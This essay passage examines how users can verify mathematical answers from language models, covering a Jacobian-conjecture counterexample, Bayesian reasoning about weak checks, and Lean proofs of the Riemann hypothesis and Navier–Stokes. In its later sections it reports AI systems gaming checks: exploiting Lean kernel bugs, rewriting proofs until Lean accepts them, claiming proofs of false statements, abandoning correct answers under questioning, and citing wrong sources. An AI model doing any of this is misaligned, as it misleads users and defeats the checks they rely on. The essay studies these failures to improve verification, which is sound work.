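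An algorithm finds these certificates, but a reader of the proof can ignore the algorithm. *WZ Theory, Chapter II* says the computer found the auxiliary function "By an algorithm!" and counts R by itself as the whole proof. Some certificates are so large that only a computer can check them. *Proof of George Andrews's and David Robbins's q-TSPP conjecture* (Koutschan, Kauers and Zeilberger, 2010) needed some as large as 7 gigabytes.

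### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026, a language model helped produce a certificate for an answer mathematicians had sought for decades. The question was the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial maps. In three dimensions, such a map takes a point (x, y, z) to another point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. The map has nine partial derivatives, three for each new coordinate, and they form a three-by-three grid called the Jacobian matrix. The determinant of this matrix, a single expression computed from the nine entries, measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map doesn't fold or crush space around any point.

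If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, its Jacobian determinant must be a nonzero constant. In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether, conversely, a nonzero constant determinant guarantees a polynomial inverse. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* notes that several mathematicians, including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, proposed proofs with subtle errors.

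A counterexample is a map whose determinant is constant although it sends two different points to the same place, since no inverse could send them back. It is easy to find maps with either property, and the difficulty lies in getting both at once. On July 19, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted one that he had found with the model Claude Fable 5. Its three coordinates are

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

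f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The determinant is −2 everywhere, and the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0).

The points need only fractions. At (0, 0, −1/4) every term containing x or y disappears, leaving f₁ = z = −1/4 and f₂ = f₃ = 0. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. Then

f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4,

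f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0,

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The last point needs no new arithmetic, because changing the signs of both x and y leaves f₁ unchanged and reverses the signs of f₂ and f₃, which are zero and so stay zero.

The determinant takes longer, but a substitution from Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, keeps it manageable. Put u = 1 + xy and γ = 2 − 3xy − x²z. Where x is not zero, the map becomes

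f₁ = (u + u² − γu³)/x², f₂ = (2 + 4u − 3γu²)/x, f₃ = γx.

We can now go from (x, y, z) to (x, u, γ) and from there to (f₁, f₂, f₃), and multiply the two determinants. In the change to (x, u, γ), u does not involve z, so the determinant is just the y-derivative of u times the z-derivative of γ, or x · (−x²) = −x³. For the change from (x, u, γ) to (f₁, f₂, f₃), expanding the three-by-three determinant and multiplying by x³ gives

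γ(−3u² − 2u³ + 3γu⁴) + (2 + 3γu² + 2γu³ − 3γ²u⁴).

Everything cancels except the 2, so this determinant is 2/x³. The product is −2. This holds wherever x ≠ 0. The determinant of the original map is a polynomial, so it must also be −2 at x = 0.

Readers who distrust the hand calculation can consult *Jacobian_Counterexample*, a file for the proof-checking program Isabelle. It lists all nine derivatives, and Isabelle verifies the determinant and the three points. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives counterexamples in every higher dimension. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions, according to Gao, whose paper dates from July and was last revised in November 2026.

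The announcement came without a derivation. When Monash Lens published its account that week, no outsider had seen how Alpöge prompted the model or what the model wrote. Mathematicians could still accept the result, because the formula and the three points were enough to settle the question. Explanations followed, including *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), which derives essentially the same map by hand.

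### Asking other models to check

Max Woolf, a data scientist, sent the map to 14 language models from different developers, none of which could search the web. His prompt came from a user who thought they had found a counterexample, and it included the formula, the determinant and the three points. Seven models confirmed the counterexample. Five rejected it, arguing that the determinant was not constant, but the calculation above shows that it is. Of the other two, MiniMax M3 ran out of space before answering, and Claude Opus 4.8 asked for more information.

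Woolf then sent the same mathematics with a different story, in which the formula had appeared when his cat jumped on the keyboard. He found the conclusions broadly similar, though some replies changed. Mercury 2, one of the five models that had rejected the map, now accepted the claims as consistent. Nemotron 3 Ultra still rejected the determinant of −2. MiniMax M3 answered this time, but its reply strayed from the conjecture. DeepSeek V4 Pro approved the map after testing it at some points, which is conclusive only with enough points. The determinant can have degree at most 14, so checking it on a full grid with 15 values for each variable, or 3,375 points, would have been enough.

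Woolf reports only one reply per model to each prompt, so the changes could be due to chance. Even so, five wrong rejections out of 14 are a good reason not to treat another model's opinion as a check. A computer-algebra system can expand the determinant in a moment, and the user can see whether the result is −2.

### Claims with no short check

So far the model has supplied an object that the user could test. Suppose it had replied instead that the running example has no elementary integrating factor. The user would have nothing to differentiate. Trying formulas that fail doesn't help much, because infinitely many remain. When all 70 of FISolver's candidates fail, the user learns only that those 70 are wrong. A claim like this needs a proof, which can be short when the claim is narrow. For example, setting x = −1 was enough to rule out every factor that is a function of x times a function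 of y. But no method works in general. Davis notes that Richardson's results also cover integration, so no algorithm can always decide whether an elementary function has an elementary integral.

The claim that μ is the simplest integrating factor is also hard to check. An equation that has one integrating factor has infinitely many, because multiplying μ by any function of H gives another. For y dx − x dy = 0, the expressions 1/y², 1/x², 1/(xy) and 1/(x² + y²) all work, and which is simplest depends on how you measure simplicity. Counting operations makes the question definite, but the answer is still hard to prove. Showing that nothing shorter than μ works for the running example would require ruling out about 300 billion expressions with five operations or fewer, even with only the vocabulary described earlier. Koutschan and colleagues had a similar problem with their enormous proof. They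 were sure it wasn't the shortest possible, but they couldn't say whether a short one exists.

Substituting y = 0 into the running example shows that this line is a solution, but substitution cannot show that a list of solutions is complete. The formula H = C was correct but missed two lines. Shafiq and colleagues describe a related difficulty with Gröbner bases, which are simplified sets of polynomial equations with the same solutions as the originals. It is easy to check that a model's answer is a Gröbner basis, but harder to check that it is one for the user's original equations.

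Their survey includes a small example, which in ordinary notation is

z = x² + y² − 1, z = 1 − x² − y², z = x, z = y − 1.

The simplified set is x = 0, y = 1, z = 0. Substituting these values into the four equations confirms that they are a solution, but doesn't rule out others. Adding the first two equations gives 2z = 0, so z must be 0, and the remaining two then give x = 0 and y = 1, so there are no other solutions. If the model supplies these steps with its answer, the user can check in a minute that no solution is missing. For large systems, the steps may be far longer than the answer.

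## Whether the origin of a checked answer matters

The half page of algebra that verified μ = e^(x/y)/(x + y)² used no information about where the formula came from. A mathematician might well say that nobody deciding whether to accept the factor needs any. The argument is short:

1. A function is an integrating factor for an equation if and only if multiplying by it makes the equation exact.
2. The check shows that μ makes the running example exact.
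3. The condition for exactness does not mention how anybody found the function.
4. So the origin of μ gives no reason to reject it.

Premise 3 applies a distinction that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). The context of discovery is how someone came to think of a claim, for example in a dream. The context of justification is the reasons for holding it true. Reichenbach held that the theory of knowledge deals only with justification.

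Textbooks treat integrating factors this way. SOWISO's *Solving ODEs by an integrating factor*, a university course text, solves t dy/dt = y + 2t³ for positive t. The standard rule gives the factor e^(−ln t), which is 1/t. The text adds that a guess of 1/t "would be as good", because it turns the equation into d(y/t) = d(t²). A student who guesses the factor therefore gets the same solutions, y = t³ + ct, as one who finds it by integrating.

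### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is hard to dispute because it is a definition, but it covers only the stated condition. A user who asks for an integrating factor may want every solution of the equation, and a correct factor doesn't supply all of them by itself, as we saw with the lines y = 0 and y = −x.

Premise 3 is true of integrating factors but not of everything. If an exam question asks for a derivation, the student has to show where the answer came from, and a bare formula earns few marks. A secret encryption key has to be unpredictable, and inspecting its digits cannot show that someone drew them at random instead of copying them from a list. Credit also depends on origin. If the model copied μ from Duarte and colleagues, they deserve a citation, but the factor is still correct.

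Most of the difficulty comes from premise 2. The algebra in the running example was a complete check, but many checks are weaker, and an answer that passes one may still be wrong.

### How much the source counts

Let r be the share of a source's answers that are correct, and let f be the chance that a wrong answer passes the check. Suppose also that correct answers always pass. The probability that an answer is correct, given that it passed, is then

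P(correct | passed) = r/(r + (1 − r)f).

This is Bayes' rule, and counting gives the same result. Of 1,000 formulas from a model with r = 0.3, 300 are right and 700 are wrong. If f = 0.01, all 300 right formulas pass and so do about 7 wrong ones, so the share of passing formulas that are right is 300/307, or about 0.98. If f = 0.5, about 350 wrong formulas pass and the share is 300/650, or about 0.46, which means a formula that passes is more likely to be wrong than right.

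| Share correct, r | f = 0.5 | f = 0.01 | f = 0.000001 | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.999 | over 0.9999 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.462 | 0.977 | over 0.9999 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.091 | 0.999 | 1 |

The values of r here are illustrative, since measured error rates vary between models and tasks. In the last column, r makes no difference as long as it is above zero, because the check removes every wrong answer. A source that is right once in a thousand tries is then as good as one that is right nine times in ten. The source matters more in each column further to the left. The argument by premises therefore works for a complete check, but for any other check, the origin of the answer matters more the less complete the check is.

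The source can also affect f. The wrong factor ν = e^(x/y)/(x + y) passes at a random point about once in a thousand tries. If a model tests 100,000 wrong formulas of this sort at one random point and reports only those that pass, it will report about 100. A user who repeats the test at that same point will reject none of them, so f is 1 for those formulas. Testing at a new random point brings f back down to about one in a thousand.

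A user with an incomplete check therefore has reason to ask how often the answer's source is right and whether the source could have chosen the answer to pass that particular test. Similarly, many philosophers of science give a theory more credit for predicting a result than for fitting one that was already known.

In practice f is never exactly zero, because people make mistakes even in a complete check. A second person can repeat half a page of algebra in a few minutes, but some checks are too long for anyone to repeat, or even to do once.

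### Checks that no person can follow

In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. They reduced the problem to 1,834 cases, which a computer took more than a month to check. Philosophers call a proof surveyable if a person can read it through and check it. This proof is not surveyable, and there is still no proof of the theorem that a person could check without a computer.

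Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem had made mathematics an empirical discipline. As set out in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024), his argument depends on the premise that carefully written computer programs reliably output true claims. Reasoning alone cannot establish this premise, because it is about a piece of equipment and the evidence for it comes from experience. On this argument, our knowledge of the theorem is therefore empirical, like knowledge gained from an experiment, and not a priori (based on reasoning alone). Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that this was nothing new, because mathematics had in some sense always been empirical.

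The history of another long proof gives them some support. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. According to *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, twelve referees worked on the proof for four years and then reported that they were 99% sure. Their figure was an estimate of how reliable their own checking had been. Hales then began a project to check the proof by machine, and finished it in 2014.

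Tyler Burge rejected Tymoczko's conclusion in 1998 by comparing computers with memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof may need a lemma, remember having proved it that morning, and carry on. On Burge's view, the theorem still follows from the remembered reasoning. The proof doesn't include a claim such as "my memory is reliable", so the theorem doesn't become an experimental result about the mathematician's brain. Burge holds that we are entitled to trust memory unless we find a reason to think it has failed. Appel and Haken's program examined the cases as they would have, only faster, and they knew exactly what it was doing at each stage. Burge concluded that they could trust its output as they trusted their memories, and that their knowledge of the theorem was a priori.

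Appel and Haken's understanding of the program matters to this argument. Burge contrasts the program with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius has an excellent record, that past success gives us good inductive grounds for belief, but not the kind of warrant that the program gave.

Duede and Davey put language models in the position of the genius. They imagine a neural network, trained on examples to tell which graphs (networks of points and lines) need no more than four colours, that has never made a mistake in testing. When run on the 1,834 cases, it classifies them all as four-colourable. They argue that because nobody can say what procedure the network follows, we cannot regard it as having done our reasoning for us, so the result is strong inductive evidence but not mathematical knowledge.

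The formula shows how strong such evidence can be. With no check, every wrong answer passes, so f = 1 and the probability of a correct answer is simply r. An unchecked answer from a source that is right 99.9% of the time therefore has a 0.999 probability of being correct, which is higher than the 0.977 for an answer from a model with r = 0.3 that has passed a fairly strict test. Duede and Davey could accept this calculation, because their objection concerns the kind of grounds a person has, and a track record is not a proof, however high r is.

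They see two ways to get mathematical knowledge from an opaque model. In one, the output is short enough for people to check. For example, researchers used a language model to write programs that search for large cap sets, which are collections of points in a certain grid with no three distinct points adding up to zero. In eight dimensions, the programs eventually produced a cap set with 512 points, beating the previous record of 496, and mathematicians verified it. The integrating factor in the running example is also short enough for people to check.

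The other way is for the model to write a formal proof that a second program can check step by step. The proof may be far too long for anyone to read, but people only have to understand the second program, which can be simple. Duede and Davey argue that if this program reports no errors, we know the theorem a priori, just as Appel and Haken did, even though nobody can follow how the model found the proof.

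### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs of this strict kind. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. A large part of Lean translates what the user writes into elementary logical steps, and a small part, the kernel, checks those steps. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs.

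The check of μ ended with an identity that shows how this works:

(y − 2x − 1)(xy + y²) − (x² + x − xy − y²)(x − y) = −(x + 1)(x² + y²).

A user can type this equation in as a theorem about all real numbers x and y and add the command "ring". The command runs a program that puts both sides into a standard form and writes a proof, from the basic laws of arithmetic, that they are equal. The kernel then checks the proof, so the user needs to trust the kernel but not whatever wrote the proof. If the ring program has a bug, or if a language model wrote the proof instead, the kernel should still reject any step that doesn't follow.

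The kernel does not check whether the theorem is the one the user had in mind. Suppose the user wants to state in Lean that μ makes the running example exact and writes that the y-derivative of μP equals the x-derivative of μQ for all real x and y. Lean gives every expression a value, so by convention dividing by zero gives zero, and a derivative that doesn't exist is also zero. At the point (2, 0), these conventions make the y-derivative 0 and the x-derivative 1/4. The theorem as stated is therefore false, although μ is a correct integrating factor. The user has to add the conditions that y and x + y are not zero.

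That mistake would be discovered when the proof failed, but a mistake in the opposite direction might go unnoticed. If the user accidentally adds two contradictory conditions, such as y > 0 and y < 0, then no point satisfies both. The theorem is then true of any formula, including the wrong factor ν, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it.

Such mistakes do occur. In January 2026, someone claimed a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, using an existing Lean version of the problem. In the Lean community's chat archive (2026), Tomas Skrivan recalls that version as mostly AI-generated and judges it wrong. He objects, among other things, that the time T in the definition of a solution is a real number. A real number is finite, while the famous problem about these equations asks for solutions that last for ever. After OpenAI announced its own solution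 in September, a commenter on Computational Complexity thought an error was more likely to come from a wrongly coded statement than from a bug in Lean.

### Bugs in the checker

Lean does have bugs, though. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how the company used one to produce a very short proof of the theorem. The bug involves a function that extracts part of a text. For a request for one character at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition of the function returns an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Together, the two results prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

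The false proof used an option that tells Lean to trust the compiler's result for a calculation, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean records this trust as an extra axiom, an assumption accepted without proof. A one-line command lists the axioms that any theorem depends on. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three standard axioms, and running the command on the false proof shows a fourth.

A bug in the kernel itself is more serious, and there was one in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with the help of AI. The conjecture says that you will always reach 1 if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The kernel accepted the disproof only because it failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. According to de Moura's account, excerpted in skybrian-links'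 *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers posted a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

The same false proof passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen a report of the nanoda bug. The release note in *The Lean Language Reference* (Lean, 2026) advises anyone who might receive a malicious proof to use the latest version of nanoda as well.

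In the formula, f for Lean is tiny if wrong proofs come from people's honest mistakes, which are very unlikely to hit a gap in the kernel. It may be much larger if they come from a system that searches for anything the kernel will accept. A second kernel helps to the extent that its faults are independent of the first one's. If two kernels each accept one in a thousand wrong proofs, independently, about one in a million gets past both. But a third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because the relevant part of its design was copied from that kernel, so adding it would not have helped here.

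The incident also bears on the argument between Tymoczko and Burge. On Burge's view, we may trust a transparent program by default unless we have a reason to doubt it, and anyone who knew about the July bug had one. To restore trust, they needed to know two facts about equipment, that they had a corrected version and that other checkers agreed. Tymoczko's premise about reliable programs therefore seems to be needed here, at least for proofs from a source that may be exploiting the checker. Burge could still reply that such facts remove a doubt but are not grounds for the theorem. The two views differ about what kind of knowledge this is, but neither justifies skipping the second checker.

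### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the Jacobian counterexample, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even numbers, has real part 1/2. The function's zeros control how evenly the prime numbers fall among the whole numbers. Alpöge worked with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean and came with a four-page note but no conventional paper. In the note, Alpöge admits to not yet being an expert in the parts Claude worked out and warns that the summary of them "might make zero sense", as the Hindustan Times reported.

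A day later, the Lean community and the contributors to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reprinted their joint statement in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026). The statement follows four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published the week before to ask about any proof "checked in Lean".

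Buzzard's list starts with whether the formal statement is the right one. Alpöge and Claude did not write the statement, which was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year earlier. It is one line long, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it. It has a great advantage over a statement written alongside its proof, because nobody could have worded it to make this proof easier.

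Dozens of people reported that the code compiled, meaning that Lean processed all of it without errors, and that they obtained the same proof file. Andrew Sutherland of MIT documented a rebuild on a machine with no network connection. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, the rebuild reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the file exactly.

Buzzard also asks whether the code proves that statement and not a similar one. A theorem in Alpöge's library could have the right name but rely on a definition that had been changed. The community therefore wrote the statement in a new file that imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared it with the theorem that the library proves, and the two statements matched.

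That leaves the possibility that the proof exploits a flaw in Lean. Several checkers in different programming languages, including the official kernel, accepted it. They worked on an exported list of logical steps, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Sutherland found that the main theorems use only the three standard axioms, which rules out a trick like the one Trail of Bits used. For two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, there is also a formal argument, useful after the events of July, that they accept no false proof. It assumes set theory. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs, and a bug in either of these two would also have to be compatible with the proof that they have none.

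Mathematicians have announced many failed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, so r for a new claim is very small and a check has to be extremely strict. If one claimed proof in 10,000 were right, a proof that passed a check with f = 0.001 would have about a 9% chance of being correct. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was 98 or 99% certain before the joint statement appeared, according to a news report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Sutherland later put the chance of anything odd at "approximately zero", Xataka reports.

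This is almost exactly the case that Duede and Davey described two years earlier, with an opaque model, a stored proof that nobody can read, and a checker that people understand. It differs from the four-colour theorem in that Appel and Haken designed the procedure their computer followed, while nobody designed the steps by which Claude arrived at this proof. If Duede and Davey are right, this difference doesn't affect whether mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true. The checkers didn't use Alpöge's note or anything else about how the proof was produced.

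Few of the people who accept the result have read the code of a Lean kernel, so they rely on the testimony of those who have. Most mathematicians are in the same position with most theorems. Many who accept the result also complain that they have learned little from the proof so far, but the checks were never meant to provide understanding.

### A Lean proof that differs from its paper

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, announced on September 8, came as both a paper in ordinary mathematical language and a version in Lean. The company described the Lean code as a formalisation of the paper's results. Readers might naturally conclude that Lean had checked the paper.

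Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found differences between the original paper and the Lean code, including one in the paper's Lemma 8.6. The lemma concerns a function F on a two-dimensional surface and an operation N^(−1) that undoes a certain derivative. It bounds the first m derivatives of N^(−1)F using the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs the first m + 5. That theorem is weaker because it assumes more about F to reach the same kind of conclusion, so Lean has not verified the paper's stronger lemma.

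Counting powers shows where the extra derivative comes from. F is a sum of waves with different frequencies k. For a wave of frequency k, applying N^(−1) adds at most one power of 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives adds another m. Control over m + 4 derivatives of F removes m + 4 powers, leaving (1 + |k|)^(−3). In two dimensions the sum of this over all frequencies is finite, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof instead uses a sum with the power −4, which requires a fifth extra derivative. The paper's estimate therefore looks right, given its earlier bound on N^(−1), but the reason to believe it is this calculation, not the Lean code.

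In the other example, both the result and the method differ. The paper bounds a quantity involving the fluid's pressure using B_R, a measure of the difference between two solutions. The Lean version also needs a second measure, A_R, which involves the derivatives of that difference. The paper cites a known theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, but the Lean proof doesn't use that theorem. Neither example shows a mistake in the paper, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that it contains one.

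The researchers show how this can happen with a much simpler claim, that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. This is true because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, which is −1 at x = 0, where p is 1, and asked it to translate that proof into Lean. The chatbot returned a correct Lean proof with the correct factors. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation would think the original proof was sound.

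When the only test of success is whether Lean accepts the result, a model can keep revising its proof until it passes, and the test doesn't reward staying close to the original. If the original is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it. Translating the Lean proof back into English would not show whether it matches the original, since somebody would still have to compare the translation with both texts. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical language in every case. As with Richardson's theorem on formulas, this doesn't stop people from checking a particular paper, but they have to do the checking themselves.

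The practical damage to OpenAI's result is probably small. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean code certifies the theorem but not the individual estimates in the paper, so a mathematician who uses one of those estimates elsewhere has to check it in the usual way.

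If a model's reply includes a derivation of the integrating factor μ = e^(x/y)/(x + y)², the exactness check confirms only the formula. A wrong derivation can end in a correct formula, so a user who wants to apply the steps to another equation has to check each one.

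## Correct answers beside false ones from the same model

Someone who has verified μ = e^(x/y)/(x + y)² and then asks the model where the formula comes from may get a false reply, such as a derivation with a wrong step or the title of a book that doesn't contain the formula. Researchers call a false statement a hallucination if a model presents it as established fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

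Definitions of hallucination vary, and the choice matters for new results. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier mathematical framework with no separate notion of truth, in which a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. By that definition, a correct integrating factor for an equation nobody had studied would be a hallucination. A user deciding whether to rely on a formula needs the ordinary definition, under which a hallucination must be false.

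### How answers and reasoning come apart

The equation y dx − x dy = 0 can illustrate the four combinations of right or wrong answers with sound or unsound reasoning. A right answer with sound reasoning could start from the rule that an integrating factor in y alone, if one exists, is the exponential of ∫ (Q_x − P_y)/P dy. Here P = y and Q = −x, so the integrand is −2/y, and for positive y the factor is 1/y².

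A model that subtracts the derivatives in the wrong order gets y² instead. Its reasoning looks plausible, but multiplying by y² gives unequal derivatives, 3y² and −y², so the answer is wrong. If the model also drops a minus sign later, the two errors cancel and it gets 1/y², a right answer from faulty reasoning. A model may also give 1/y², then withdraw this right answer, apologise and switch to y² when the user asks whether it is sure. The exactness check accepts 1/y² and rejects y², whatever working or apology comes with them.

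### The beam

*ChatGPT and beam bending redux* (2025), by an engineer who blogs as Dr. Drang, describes a conversation that produced several of these combinations. The problem is to find how far the free tip of a cantilever, a beam fixed at one end and free at the other, sinks under a load P at its midpoint. The beam has length L, E measures the stiffness of its material, and I depends on the shape of its cross-section.

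ChatGPT answered 5PL³/(48EI), which is correct. The inner half behaves like a cantilever of length L/2 with the load at its end. By the standard formulas, that end sinks PL³/(24EI) and tilts by PL²/(8EI). The outer half stays straight and continues at this angle for a distance L/2, which adds PL³/(16EI) and brings the total to 5PL³/(48EI).

Dr. Drang then asked for an explanation. ChatGPT began with the bending moment, the turning effect that makes the beam curve. At a distance x from the fixed end, its size is P(L/2 − x) up to the load and zero beyond it, but ChatGPT used PL/2 for the inner half of the beam and P(L − x) for the outer half. When the result disagreed with its first answer, it looked for an algebra mistake, found none, and decided that the correct deflection was 11PL³/(48EI).

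That result does follow from ChatGPT's moments. The midpoint sinks PL³/(16EI), the slope there adds PL³/(8EI) at the tip, and the curvature of the outer half adds PL³/(24EI). The coefficients add up to (3 + 6 + 2)/48, or 11/48. ChatGPT calculated correctly from false premises and then favored the result over the right answer.

Its references were no better. ChatGPT gave a correct general formula, Pa²(3L − a)/(6EI), where a is the distance from the fixed end to the load. Setting a = L/2 gives 5/48. But ChatGPT cited Table 27 of *Roark's Formulas for Stress and Strain*, a table unrelated to beams. The formula is in an appendix to a textbook by Gere and Timoshenko, but ChatGPT first named the wrong chapter of that book and later denied that the book contained the formula. On one more attempt, it derived 5/48 correctly apart from a sign error.

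In *Claude tries beam bending* (2025), Dr. Drang reported that a reader, Leon Cowle, gave Claude Sonnet the same problem. Claude also answered 5/48 at first, but when asked to explain, it said it had made an error. It then wrote down the correct moments, differential equation and conditions for joining the two halves, skipped the algebra, and gave the answer as 11PL³/(48EI). Dr. Drang found it strange that two models reached the same wrong answer through different mistakes. Because they did, anyone who asked both for a second opinion would have seen them agree on 11/48.

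Both were free versions from July 2025, and stronger models may well handle the problem throughout. Dr. Drang also remarked that code from ChatGPT can be tested, while a beam formula needs an explanation and proper references. That is true of the bare fraction, but the user could ask for the whole deflection curve:

y = Px²(3L/2 − x)/(6EI) up to the load, and y = PL²(3x − L/2)/(24EI) beyond it.

Differentiating the two pieces twice gives P(L/2 − x)/(EI) and zero, as the moments require. The curve is level at the fixed end, the pieces meet at the midpoint with the same slope, and setting x = L gives 5/48. A user who knows the correct moments can check this without an explanation from the model.

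### Studies that grade the reasoning

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for full proofs. Each model tried every problem four times, and two experts graded each solution. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, although leading models were already matching strong human contestants in competitions that ask only for a number. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. In one case, a model correctly worked out that every even number satisfied a condition but gave its final answer as 2.

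Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, graded answers and steps on the same 200 problems. A typical problem asks for the largest C such that

√(a² + (1−b)²) + √(b² + (1−c)²) + √(c² + (1−a)²)

is never less than C. Trying a = b = c = 1/2 gives 3√2/2, which happens to be the right answer, but one trial doesn't show that no other values give less. One automated judge compared the final answers, and four others looked for specific faults, such as generalising from a single example. Of 29 models, Grok 3 mini had the most right answers, 71.5%, but only 6.0% of its solutions passed all five judges. For o1 the figures were 62.5% and 8.0%. The most common fault was a logical gap, and a step that lacks a justification may still be true, so these figures don't mean that nearly all the solutions contained falsehoods.

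Models have become much better at writing proofs since then. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from a group at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, reports results from May 2026. The last column comes from a test in which the researchers altered statements from recent papers to make them false and asked the models to prove them. A model passed if it identified the statement as false or reported that it had no proof.

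| Model | Final-answer problems | 2026 olympiad proofs | False statements handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs but also claimed to prove more than 60% of the false statements. Its skill at proving true statements was a poor predictor of how it would respond to false ones.

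How often a recent model's right answer comes with bad reasoning depends on what counts as bad. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They judged 83 answers wrong and 154 right, and found a false step in 24 of the solutions with right answers. In most of those 24, the model had repaired the error, or the error concerned a side remark or a number that didn't affect the result. The argument failed in only two. In one of these, the model was asked whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency, and it answered that the frequency falls because the amplitude falls. The frequency does fall, but because the mute adds mass.

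In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) counted shortcuts instead of false steps, so a solution could count as bad even if every step was valid. Across 11 models, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the correct answers came from guessing, searching or something similar where the problem called for a derivation. The graders were also models, which agreed with human experts about three-quarters of the time and missed more shortcuts than they wrongly flagged. One problem was to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until the product matched. This solution fails if the problem is meant to test number theory, but the answer is certain because a whole number factors into primes in only one way. Ren and colleagues allow trying candidates where that is an accepted method and the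 check is conclusive, as it is for an integrating factor.

Knowing that an answer is right can also make errors in the working harder to find. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for false steps in the physics solutions. Seeing the correct answer helped the models catch errors in solutions that ended wrongly, but there was no sign that it helped when the solution ended correctly. The researchers then told seven of the models that a solution's wrong answer was known to be correct. In 177 cases, a model had earlier located the first error exactly without seeing a reference answer. In 98 of these, it now judged the solution error-free. A user who wants another model to examine the derivation of μ should probably not mention that μ has passed its check.

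### Why training rewards guessing

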